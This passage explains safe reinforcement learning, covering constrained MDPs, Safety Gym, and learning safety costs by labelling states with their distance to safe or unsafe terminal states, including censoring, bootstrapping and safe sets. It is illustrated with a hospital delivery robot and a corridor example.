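# Learned safety costs in reinforcement learning: labelling states by their distance to a terminal state, and constraining the agent with the result

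## Rewards, costs and constraints: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid causing harm once it is trained, and ideally during training too. Researchers often express this requirement as a safety cost, a number separate from the reward that measures harm or danger at each step. Engineers usually write the cost by hand, but a model can also learn it from records of earlier runs. For example, each recorded situation can be labelled with the number of steps left before the run ended and whether it ended safely or in failure.

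### A delivery robot

A small robot carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. Its *state* at any moment is everything that affects what happens next, including its position and speed, its battery charge, and the people and trolleys near it. In each state the robot picks an *action*, such as turning left or braking. The next state depends partly on the action and partly on chance, since a door may open at any time. The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to every action in each state, and training means changing the policy. Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

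One run is an *episode*. It can end with the robot reaching a *terminal state*, which may be safe (docked at the ward) or unsafe (at the bottom of the stairs). Some episodes stop for another reason, such as a time limit, before the robot reaches a terminal state.

At each step the robot receives a *reward*, a number for progress on its task. Suppose that it gets 100 points on docking and nothing before. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

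$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a delivery at step 50 adds about 60 points to the return and a delivery at step 100 about 37, so a faster robot earns a higher return. The same policy yields different returns from one episode to the next because of chance, so the agent maximises the *expected* return, which is the average over the episodes that its policy would produce.

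This reward does not account for the people in the corridor. If brushing past patients saves ten steps, the policy with the highest expected return may well include doing so.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps all of the above and adds a cost function and a limit. The robot's cost might be 1 at every step in which it touches a person or a wall, and 0 otherwise. The agent's problem then becomes

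$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here π is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that π produces. The limit d is the budget. A policy that meets the inequality is feasible, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest expected return. The problem can also include several costs, each with its own bound, as in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022). For example, the robot could have one limit on contacts and another on energy use.

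How much harm a budget permits depends on whether it limits a discounted or an undiscounted sum. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) uses the discounted formula above but notes that many tasks limit the undiscounted sum over the episode. A robot that averages 0.025 contacts per step over a 1,000-step episode has an undiscounted total of 25, but a discounted total of about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. A designer who used 25 as the limit in the discounted formula would therefore permit about ten times as much contact as intended. Discounting also gives late harm little weight, so a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted total.

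### An average over episodes, and harm in any one of them

The inequality limits the average cost over episodes. Suppose the budget is one contact step per episode, undiscounted. One policy touches a wall for a single step in every episode. Another makes no contact in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the remaining one it presses a patient against a door for 100 steps. Both have an expected total cost of 1, so both are feasible, and the second is the better solution if it delivers slightly faster. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, call this weakness "expectation myopia", because many safe episodes can offset a rare catastrophe. The weakness is in how the problem is formulated, so a better algorithm would not fix it. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, observe that individual trajectories can violate the safety condition even when training has found the optimum.

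How much an average reveals about single episodes depends on the size of the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality that connects the two:

$$\Pr(\text{the episode visits an unsafe state}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of unsafe steps in the episode}] .$$

If the cost is undiscounted and equals 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the right-hand side is the expected total cost. A budget of 0.01 then guarantees that the probability of reaching an unsafe state in an episode is at most 1%. A budget of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability can never exceed 1. A budget of zero constrains individual episodes as well as the average, because costs cannot be negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of reaching an unsafe state is zero.

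Setting d = 0 to rule out all harm raises two practical difficulties. First, Gu and colleagues warn that a bound of zero may leave the agent with very poor reward. For example, a robot that must never touch anything may learn to stay in the pharmacy. Second, an agent estimates its expected cost from a finite number of episodes, and even a thousand episodes without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of about three in a thousand. Chemingui and colleagues add that the estimate is especially unstable during training, because each update to the policy also changes how often rare failures occur.

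Other formulations constrain the episode or the step directly. Wachi and colleagues review seven common formulations. One caps the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state; another requires the total cost to stay under the limit with probability 1; a stricter one requires the cost at every step to stay under a threshold with probability 1. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, treats this per-step version as a separate decision problem with a hard constraint on every state transition. A robot that is already sliding towards the stairs, however, may have no action left that satisfies the per-step constraint. For states where no policy can keep the agent safe, Li and colleagues replace the reward objective with that of minimising the worst future violation.

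The CMDP describes the policy that the agent should end up with, and many algorithms satisfy the constraint only at convergence, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They require the expected cost to stay within d for the policy of every training episode. To guarantee this, the designers must start with a rough model of how the robot moves and at least one policy that is safe under every version of that model they consider plausible. A single episode can still go badly, because the limit applies only to the expected cost.

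### The Safety Gym argument for a separate cost

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, November 2019) makes the best-known case against simply subtracting points for collisions instead of using a constraint. It proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and introduces Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes among hazards. Every environment returns reward and cost separately.

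To build hazard avoidance into a single reward, the designer must choose the size of the penalty. No formula converts a safety requirement, such as "at most one collision in a thousand trips", into the penalty that achieves it, so the designer has to train the agent and check the result. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car can drive recklessly and still profit after paying the fines. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

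Ray and colleagues also objected that a fixed penalty, even one that leads to a safe final policy, does not ensure that the agent is safe while it learns. They argued that a budget suits safety requirements because, past some point, reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and the agent may as well focus on its task.

The argument about the designer's choice is stronger, because a budget, unlike a penalty, is in units that an engineer can discuss with a hospital. The point about training is weaker support for the CMDP in particular, since many CMDP algorithms also break their constraints while they learn, as Vignola and colleagues found seven years later. The argument also does not show that a suitable penalty never exists, only that nobody can work it out from the requirement in advance.

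Critics of constrained reinforcement learning held that it only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function, which can be wrong in the same ways. Ray and colleagues replied that the techniques that learn reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions, and that a learned cost may be easier to reuse. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another. They offered this as a conjecture and did not test it.

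The CMDP remains the most common mathematical framework for safe reinforcement learning, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which repeats the warning that an agent penalised 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Lim and Yoo keep the constrained problem as it was in 2019 but adapt the training method to current conditions. They rebuilt Safety Gym tasks to run in many parallel copies on graphics processors, where each copy contributes only a short fragment of an episode before the next policy update. The limit, however, applies to the cost of a whole episode. Much of their paper therefore concerns how to estimate that cost from fragments, by starting the copies at different points of the episode, and how to tighten the limit to allow for error in the estimate.

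### Why a cost may have to be learned

All of this assumes a cost function. In Safety Gym the default cost is an indicator, which is 1 when an unsafe interaction occurs and 0 otherwise. This is easy to write but hard to learn from. For the hospital robot, the cost is 0 both one step short of the stairs and at the dock. Over enough episodes an agent can learn that the first state tends to lead to a fall, but it has to infer this from the falls.

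Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, show how severe this problem can be when the agent has only a fixed set of records. They generated 5,000 episodes of simulated highway driving from policies that ignored safety. An automatic evaluator cut off each drive when the car first came within 0.2 units of another vehicle, so an unsafe drive carried a single cost of 1 at its last step. They then trained a model to predict future cost from these labels. It predicted high cost at the unsafe endings and almost none elsewhere, even in states where the car was already dangerously close to traffic. Labelling every step by hand would solve this, but they consider that prohibitively expensive.

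Gelo and colleagues trained a second model to estimate an episode's total cost from the drive so far, and set each step's cost to the change in that estimate. The predicted cost then rose gradually as the car approached other vehicles, and the rate of violations fell roughly fivefold on highway driving and a robot-arm task. By construction, the new costs add up to the old total for each recorded episode, so the same policies stay feasible under the same undiscounted budget. Other costs that grow as a failure comes nearer will generally have a different total, so the old budget would impose a different constraint. Gelo and colleagues also caution that their model learns statistical associations, so it identifies risky situations but not necessarily the actions that caused the risk.

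Sometimes even the indicator is impractical to write. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of driving, where the reward is simple (time to the destination) but a cost would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and other unsafe behaviour. People disagree about where these begin, and a program that checks for them must track every vehicle and pedestrian nearby, which is slow in a detailed simulator. Their method instead shows stretches of driving to a human or automatic evaluator, who marks a stretch unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A classifier then learns a cost for individual states by giving each state the label of its stretch. This mislabels safe states that occur mostly in unsafe stretches. In the paper's analysis, which assumes feedback on every state, the learned cost errs only by marking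 safe states as unsafe, so a policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true one. This guarantee does not extend to a neural network trained on limited feedback.

A cost can also be learned from labels that count the steps to a terminal state, which require only a record of how each episode ended. Whatever the source of the cost, suppose a model estimates the danger of each state s as a number $\hat c(s)$. The designer can use this number in three ways. The first is to subtract it from the reward, so that the hospital robot maximises $r - w\hat c$ for some fixed penalty weight w and gives up a little speed to stay clear of the stairs. The second is to leave the reward unchanged and bound the expected total of $\hat c$ by a budget, as in the CMDP. The third is to have the robot check $\hat c$ before each move and reject any action that leads to a state above a threshold,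 however much reward it could reach through that state.

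## Labelling states by the number of steps to a terminal state

Training a model to predict danger requires states labelled with numbers, and recorded episodes can supply these labels. In this section, the labels count the steps to an unsafe terminal state, such as the bottom of the stairs, except where a method borrowed from another setting counts the steps to a goal.

### The procedure

During an episode a program stores the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and the reason the episode stopped. If $s_T$ is an unsafe terminal state, the program counts backwards from it. The state just before the failure gets the number 1, the state before that gets 2, and in general

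$$n_t = T - t .$$

If the robot never reached an unsafe state during the episode, $n_t = \infty$ for every state on the path. The program turns each $n_t$ into a label and adds the state and its label to a replay buffer, a store of past experience. A neural network trains on random batches from the buffer, and the cycle repeats as the agent collects new episodes.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) run this procedure while the agent is still learning its task. They call the label "steps-to-cost". In some of their tasks an unsafe state does not end the episode (a simulated robot can cross a hazard and carry on), so they count the steps to an unsafe state whether or not it is terminal.

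The same state usually appears on several paths with different labels. A network trained with squared error learns the average of those labels, while one trained to predict the probability of each label learns how often each occurred. Either prediction summarises how past episodes continued from that state and similar ones. Mani and colleagues point out that in a small world with discrete cells, their model amounts to a table of these frequencies.

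### Four forms of label

The simplest label is the count itself, with a cap H that replaces the infinite values:

$$y_t = \min(n_t, H).$$

H is the safety horizon. A label of H means that the failure came H or more steps later, or never. Since a larger distance means less danger, the designer has to reverse the prediction to use it as a cost, for instance as $1 - y/H$. States with different risks can also have the same average label. With H = 40, a mean of about 20 could describe a state that always leads to failure in 20 steps, or one that leads to failure at the next step half the time and otherwise never does.

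Another form records only whether a failure came soon:

$$y_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n_t \le k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues use this label in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first posted in 2016), where the prediction serves as a penalty on the agent's reward. They call k the "fear radius". When a catastrophe occurs, the k states before it go into a danger buffer with label 1, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer with label 0. A network trained on these labels estimates the probability of failure within k steps. Lipton and colleagues found that too small a radius does not help, because the network then predicts danger only where the catastrophe is already inevitable. If the hospital robot needs five steps to brake, k has to be larger than five.

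Mani and colleagues keep more of the information. Their network outputs a probability $p_i(s)$ for each step count i from 1 to H, and the probabilities add up to 1. The last one, $p_H$, stands for staying safe throughout the horizon. For a state with capped count $y_t$, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}[y_t = i]\,\log p_i(s_t) = -\log p_{y_t}(s_t),$$

so the network pays a high price when it gave a low probability to what then happened. In practice they group the counts into bins four steps wide, with a horizon of 80 steps for two navigation tasks and 40 elsewhere, which leaves 20 or 10 outputs. The loss treats the bins as unrelated categories, so a prediction that misses by one bin costs as much as one that misses by ten. A designer can derive the other labels' averages from this distribution: the mean capped count is $\sum_i i\,p_i$, and the probability of failure within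 k steps, for k below H, is $p_1 + \dots + p_k$.

A fixed horizon misses failures that are inevitable but far away. Mani and colleagues illustrate this with a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track cannot avoid that state, but the start is labelled "safe" because the failure is more steps away than the horizon covers.

The discounted label has no horizon at which it stops:

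$$y_t = \gamma^{n_t}, \qquad \text{with } \gamma^{\infty} = 0 .$$

The label $\gamma^n$, where n is the number of steps to the failure, is close to 1 just before the failure and shrinks towards 0 further back. If a robot had a chance of 1 − γ of being retired at each step, $\gamma^n$ would be the probability that it was still running by the time the failure occurred. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the complement, $1-\gamma^{L}$, as the "survival mass" of a recorded path, where L is the number of states left before the failure. At γ = 0.99, a path with 10 states left has a survival mass of about 0.10, and one with 300 left has about 0.95. The paper's method for teaching robots to reach goals weights each training example by its survival mass, so short paths that end in a crash count for less.

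A designer can also use the number of steps to weight each example in the loss, rather than to set its label. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a safety critic for a walking robot on binary labels, where 1 means that no failure occurs within the next H steps. A safe example has weight 1, and an unsafe one has weight $\gamma_{\text{label}}^{\,n}$, where n is the number of steps to the failure. They reason that a distant failure is less certain evidence against a state than an imminent one. If the robot falls 30 steps after a state, many of the steps in between could have caused the fall.

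### A worked example

Take a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 6. Cell 0 is a pit and cell 6 is a dock, and the robot moves one cell left or right at each step. The buffer holds three recorded paths:

- the falling path, 3-2-1-0;
- the docking path, 3-4-5-6;
- the cut-off path, 3-4-3-4-3, which a time limit of four steps brought to an end.

The robot was in cell 3 five times. If we use a cap of 4, a radius of 3 and γ = 0.9, and mark every path that did not reach the pit as safe, cell 3 gets the following labels.

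| Visit to cell 3 | What followed | Capped count | Fell within 3 steps | Discounted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling path, start | pit after 3 steps | 3 | 1 | 0.729 |
| Docking path, start | dock after 3 steps | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-off path, start | 4 more steps, no ending | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-off path, after 2 steps | 2 more steps, no ending | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-off path, after 4 steps | nothing more | 4 | 0 | 0 |
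| Mean | | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.146 |

The distribution over step counts 1 to 4 is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8). Cells 1 and 2 occur only on the falling path, so their discounted labels are 0.9 and 0.81. Cells 4 and 5 get a discounted label of 0 at every visit.

The forms cannot be converted into one another after averaging. Raising 0.9 to the mean capped count, $0.9^{3.8}$, gives 0.67, more than four times the mean discounted label. Most of the 3.8 comes from visits where the robot did not fall, and the cap gives each of them a finite distance.

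The training details also change what the output means. Lipton and colleagues draw half of each training batch from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer, so that the network keeps seeing failures after they have become rare. In the corridor the danger buffer holds cells 3, 2 and 1 once each, and the safe buffer holds eight states, of which four are cell 3. Cell 3 therefore makes up a third of the danger half and half of the safe half, and the network learns a danger of

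$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12} = 0.4,$$

twice the share of visits that ended in a fall. The weighting of Ju and colleagues pulls the other way. With $\gamma_{\text{label}} = 0.9$ the one unsafe visit counts 0.729 against four safe visits at full weight, so the estimated danger falls from 0.2 to 0.154. Ju and colleagues also keep separate safe and unsafe buffers and mix them in a fixed ratio, which shifts the output again. Neither number is wrong as a ranking of states, but a designer who sets a threshold of "5 per cent risk" on such an output is not limiting the risk to 5 per cent.

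### Paths that were cut off

The table treats the docking path and the cut-off path alike, although they contain different information. After docking, the robot can no longer fall in that episode, so its distance to the pit is infinite. The cut-off path stopped only because time ran out. It shows that the robot stayed out of the pit for at least four, two and zero more steps after its three visits to cell 3, but not what would have happened next.

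Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, has dealt with this problem for decades. It calls an observation *right-censored* if it stops before the event, so that the recorded time is at most the true time. The survey *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) describes right-censoring as the most common kind of censoring. Another kind is interval censoring, where the event is known only to have happened within some period, as when a guard finds the robot in the pit in the morning.

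Two simple ways to treat a censored path err in opposite directions. If the program counts the time limit as a failure, every state near the limit looks dangerous. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) describes a related error in data on patients and customers, where typical estimators ignore the survival time after observation stops and so systematically underestimate how well a policy performs. If the program instead counts the time limit as a safe ending, as in the table, states near the limit look safer than the evidence warrants. The last visit to cell 3 provides no information, but it lowers the average as much as a successful docking does.

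Mani and colleagues make the second choice and label every state on a path without a failure with the full horizon, H. Only states fewer than H steps before the cut-off can be mislabelled, because the robot is known to have survived for at least H steps after every earlier state. With a horizon of 80 and an episode of 1,000 steps, fewer than 8 per cent of the states are affected. Li, Duan and colleagues also count time-limit endings as survival. They train a network on yes-or-no labels that record whether the robot outlasted a randomly drawn horizon, and note that these labels are correct on average only for data without censoring. At γ = 0.99, the drawn horizon extends past the cut-off in under 1 per cent of cases for a state with 500 steps left, but in 37 per cent for a state with 100 left.

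Lipton and colleagues' pseudocode avoids the error by adding a state to the safe buffer only after more than k further steps have passed without a catastrophe. The last states of an unfinished path therefore get no label. This is sound for a yes-or-no label with a short radius, but it discards some of the evidence.

Survival analysis keeps that part by estimating a *hazard* for each step: the probability that the failure happens exactly n steps ahead, given that it has not happened sooner. If N is the unknown number of steps to failure,

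$$h(n \mid s) = \Pr(N = n \mid N \ge n,\, s), \qquad \Pr(N > n \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-h(j\mid s)\big).$$

A path that failed after n steps adds $\log h(n) + \sum_{j<n}\log(1-h(j))$ to the quantity that training maximises. A path censored after c steps adds $\sum_{j\le c}\log(1-h(j))$, so it counts as evidence of safety only for the c steps observed.

For cell 3, no visit led to a fall at step 1 or 2. At step 3, only the three visits at the start of each path were still under observation. One of them led to a fall, so the estimated hazard is 1/3. The estimated probability of falling within three steps is also 1/3, compared with 0.2 from the labels in the table. Five visits are far too few to trust either number, but in general, treating censored visits as safe biases the estimate of danger downwards.

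Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network with this censored likelihood. The ending that they count towards is a goal, so in their work a long time is bad. The mathematics carries over to an unsafe ending, and the survival probabilities then also give the discounted value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N}] = 1-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(N>t).$$

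Recording the docking path as censored at step 3 would wrongly imply that the docked robot might still fall. The robot stays under observation forever without falling. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots that handle objects, makes the same distinction, but the event it times is a successful placement rather than a failure. An attempt that runs out of time is right-censored, because the robot might have succeeded later, while an attempt that permanently loses the object gets an infinite time and is not censored.

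This labelling requires a log that shows whether each episode failed, finished safely or was cut off. Some software records only that an episode has ended. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface between agents and simulated environments, distinguishes *termination*, where the state reached ends the episode, from *truncation*, where time runs out. The log must also record whether each termination was safe or unsafe.

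The correction also assumes that the time of the cut-off is unrelated to how much danger the robot was in. A learning agent can break this assumption. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that was rewarded for distance covered and could see the time remaining. It learned to throw itself forward at the end, in a "photo finish", because it would fall only after the time limit. The last steps of such an episode are much more dangerous than the same number of steps from the middle, but the record shows no failure. Pardo and colleagues add that a time limit can be part of the task. If the hospital switches its robot off after four steps whatever happens, the cut-off path is complete and safe, and the time remaining should be part of the robot's state.

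### Dependence on the policy that made the data

The labels record what the robot did after each state, so they depend on its policy as well as on the corridor. Cell 3 is always three steps from the pit, but the chance of falling in from there varies with the policy. Suppose a robot steps left with a fixed probability in every cell and otherwise steps right, with no time limit. Starting in cell 3, it falls into the pit in one episode out of 2 if it steps left half the time, one out of 28 if it steps left a quarter of the time, and one out of 730 if it steps left a tenth of the time.

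Lipton and colleagues' paper uses both notions of distance. It defines a danger state by the shortest sequence of moves that leads to a catastrophe, which does not depend on the policy, but it labels states using the paths that the agent took. A state one move from the stairs is therefore labelled 0 if no robot makes that move in the recorded data.

Mani and colleagues want a prediction that depends only on the state. They argue that driving in the wrong lane is dangerous whoever is driving, so they train on experience from many policies and call the result policy-agnostic. It is more exactly an average over past policies, weighted by how often each visited the state. If half of a buffer's visits to cell 3 came from the robot that steps left half the time, and half from the robot that steps left a tenth of the time, about a quarter of the labels would record an eventual fall. The more careful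 robot, however, falls only once in 730 episodes. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that old experience becomes irrelevant as the policy changes, and their fixed-size buffer discards the oldest episodes first. In their comparison, agents did better with labels from this buffer than with labels from the current policy alone.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, are more concerned about old data. If the data include episodes from a random policy at the start of training, even a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless actions followed it. The critic must be trained on failures, but its estimate for an action should assume that a careful policy acts afterwards. They therefore train it on new episodes in which the critic already blocks actions it rates as too risky.

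Discarding old failures can leave a network with no falls to train on, and it can then lose the ability to recognise what leads to them. For this reason, Lipton and colleagues keep their danger states permanently, and Ju and colleagues keep a dedicated store of unsafe examples. Whether to keep old failures depends on how the prediction is used. For a warning signal, when the policy is still changing, broad coverage is useful and some pessimism is acceptable. A budget limits the expected cost of the current policy, which labels from earlier policies do not estimate.

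### Counting from finished episodes, or bootstrapping

A count needs the rest of the episode. The main alternative looks only one step ahead and uses the model's own prediction for everything after that, which researchers call *bootstrapping*. Let V(s) be the danger of state s under the current policy. Set V = 1 in an unsafe terminal state and V = 0 in a safe one, and everywhere else require

$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

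where s′ is the next state. This is a Bellman equation, a condition that ties the value of each state to the values of its successors. Srinivasan and colleagues use the version for pairs of a state and an action:

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where I(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the next action.

The equation has the same target as the discounted count. Replace V(s′) on the right by $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s'')]$, then do the same for V(s″), and so on. Each step along a path contributes one factor γ. A path that reaches the unsafe state after n steps ends with V = 1 and contributes $\gamma^n$, and a path that never reaches it contributes 0. Averaged over all paths,

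$$V(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}\,\Pr(N=n \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\mid s\big].$$

*PathBridger* (2026) states the same identity for the time to reach a goal. Here, as in the constrained problem, the cost is 1 at the failure and 0 before it. The episode ends at the failure, so the cost can arise only once, and V is also its expected discounted total. A discounted count $\gamma^{n}$ is one sample of this total, and the Bellman equation is another way to estimate its mean.

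Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train such a critic and observe that with γ = 1 it gives the probability of ever failing. With γ below 1, its value depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it would come. At γ = 0.9, a 20 per cent chance of falling in three steps has the value 0.146, and a certain fall in 18 steps has the value 0.150. A robot with a threshold on V treats the two situations alike, whereas a distribution over step counts would distinguish them.

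On a small data set the two methods can disagree sharply. In the corridor, four of the five visits to cell 3 have a recorded next step: one leads to cell 2 and three to cell 4. Of the three visits to cell 4, two lead back to cell 3 and one leads to cell 5. From cell 5 the robot docks, and from cell 2 it falls in two steps, so V(5) = 0 and V(2) = 0.81. Then

$$V(3) = 0.9\left(\tfrac14\cdot 0.81+\tfrac34\,V(4)\right),\qquad V(4) = 0.9\cdot\tfrac23\,V(3),$$

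which gives V(3) ≈ 0.306 and V(4) ≈ 0.184. Counting gave 0.146 and 0. No recorded path leads from cell 4 to the pit, but one robot went from cell 4 to cell 3, and another went from cell 3 to the pit. Bootstrapping joins the two pieces. With γ = 1 the same equations give cell 3 a failure probability of one half, which agrees with the fact that one of the two finished episodes ended in the pit.

Bootstrapping also handles the time limit without a survival model, provided that the program does not treat the limit as an ending. Pardo and colleagues use the predicted value of the last state when time runs out, and drop it only when the environment ends the episode. If the program instead records a safe ending at the last cell of the cut-off path, V(3) falls from 0.306 to 0.216. Pardo and colleagues tested the rule on rewards rather than costs. Their one-legged robot learned to hop for at least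 a million steps after training on episodes of only 200 steps.

Joining pieces of different paths is valid only if the state contains everything that matters for the future. Suppose the robot that fell had a loose wheel that its state does not record. The robot that paced between cells 3 and 4 had sound wheels and would not have veered into the pit, but the Bellman equation still gives its states labels that reflect the other robot's fall. A counted label avoids this error because it is based only on what happened to the robot being labelled.

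A counted label is final when the episode ends, but it reflects a single random path, so a reliable average needs many labels. A bootstrapped target depends partly on the network's own estimate, so early errors spread to neighbouring states and the target moves whenever the network changes. Both Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore compute targets with a second copy of the network that lags behind the first. However, bootstrapping copes better with changes in the policy. A count from an old episode depends on everything the old policy did afterwards, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues' target takes only the recorded next state from the old data and draws the next action from the current policy.

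The choice need not be all or nothing, and bootstrapping is not limited to the discounted value. If a robot is k steps from failure now, it will be k − 1 steps from failure after its next move. For the probability f(k | s) of failing in exactly k steps, this gives

$$f(k\mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(k-1\mid s')\big].$$

Maystre and Russo introduced a survival model based on this condition in 2022. For cell 3, the condition gives a 1/4 probability of falling within three steps, whereas the hazard estimate was 1/3. The difference comes from the middle visit on the cut-off path. The hazard estimate drops that visit after two steps, but the robot's first move took it to cell 4, from which it could not have reached the pit in the remaining two steps.

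*Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (Vargas Vieyra and Frossard, 2024) adapts the method to large neural networks. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how the observed outcome is blended with the prediction for the next state, which comes from a lagging copy of the network. This version outperformed the alternatives on data sets with long sequences, and its accuracy depended substantially on how far the copy lagged.

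## Measuring distance to a safe ending or to an unsafe one

The labels described so far count the steps to an unsafe ending. A program can just as easily count the steps to a safe one, and some researchers consider that the better measure of danger. In their view, a state is acceptable if the agent can reach a safe ending from it in a few steps, so the hospital robot may pass close to the stairs as long as it can still brake and return to its dock. The rival view is that a state is acceptable if failure is distant or unlikely, however far the robot is from a safe ending.

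### The number of steps home

A finite distance to a safe ending is evidence that the robot can reach safety, whereas a record without failures shows only that none has happened yet. If no robot has visited a state, there is no known route from it to a safe ending, so a cautious designer can rule it out by default. Distance to an unsafe ending gives no reason to avoid that state, because it has no failures on record.

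Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, use the number of steps to a safe ending to protect a robot while it learns to reach goals. They first train a safety policy in simulation, then keep it fixed while a second policy learns this task. Both test systems, a cart that balances a pole and a simulated drone, fail if they do nothing, so the robot cannot rely on an emergency stop.

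The designers choose a safe set $N_0$ of states near balance. For the cart, these are the states within 2.2 metres of the centre in which the cart's speed, the pole's angle and the pole's rotation are all within 0.05 of zero. Reaching $N_0$ does not end the episode. The episode ends in failure if the cart goes more than 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole tilts more than about 23 degrees. The safety policy receives a reward of 1 at every step in $N_0$ and 0 elsewhere. If it enters $N_0$ after T steps and then stays there, its return is

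$$G=\gamma^{T}+\gamma^{T+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{\log\big((1-\gamma)G\big)}{\log\gamma}.$$

At the paper's γ of 0.99, a return of 100 means the robot is already in $N_0$, 74 means it is 30 steps away, and 49.5 means it is 70 steps away. A network that predicts the return therefore also predicts the number of steps to $N_0$. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues train five such networks to predict the whole distribution of returns, and use the average of the largest 10 per cent of the predicted step counts.

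At each step both policies propose an action. If the predicted count for the safety policy's action exceeds an upper threshold, the safety policy takes control. The goal policy regains control once the count for its own action drops below a lower threshold. On the cart, thresholds of 70 and 30 steps gave the best compromise. With both at 30, no training run had a failure, but the cart reached few of its goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but failed far too often. On the drone, equal thresholds were safest, so the best setting may depend on the robot.

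In twelve training runs of 500,000 steps each, the cart failed at most 27 times per run, and not at all in some runs. It reached about 70 per cent of its goals, compared with 98 per cent for a standard method that ignored safety and failed much more often. In nine runs of a million steps each, the drone failed at most 7 times per run and reached almost as many goals as it did under the standard method.

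All the cart's failures at the 70 and 30 thresholds happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch to it had come too late. In a typical case, the five networks disagreed sharply just before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had rarely trained on such states. One pretrained safety policy led to no failures in three runs, while another led to more than 25. The predicted distance home is reliable only in states where the safety policy has had enough training.

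### Safe sets built from successful runs

Control engineers have a way to use the distance home without recording any failures. In *model predictive control*, a controller uses a model of the robot to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again. A short plan can look excellent and still end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state that the robot has already passed through on a successful run. These states form the safe set, and each has a value

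$$Q(x)=\begin{cases}\text{lowest recorded cost of finishing from } x & \text{if } x \text{ is in the safe set}\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

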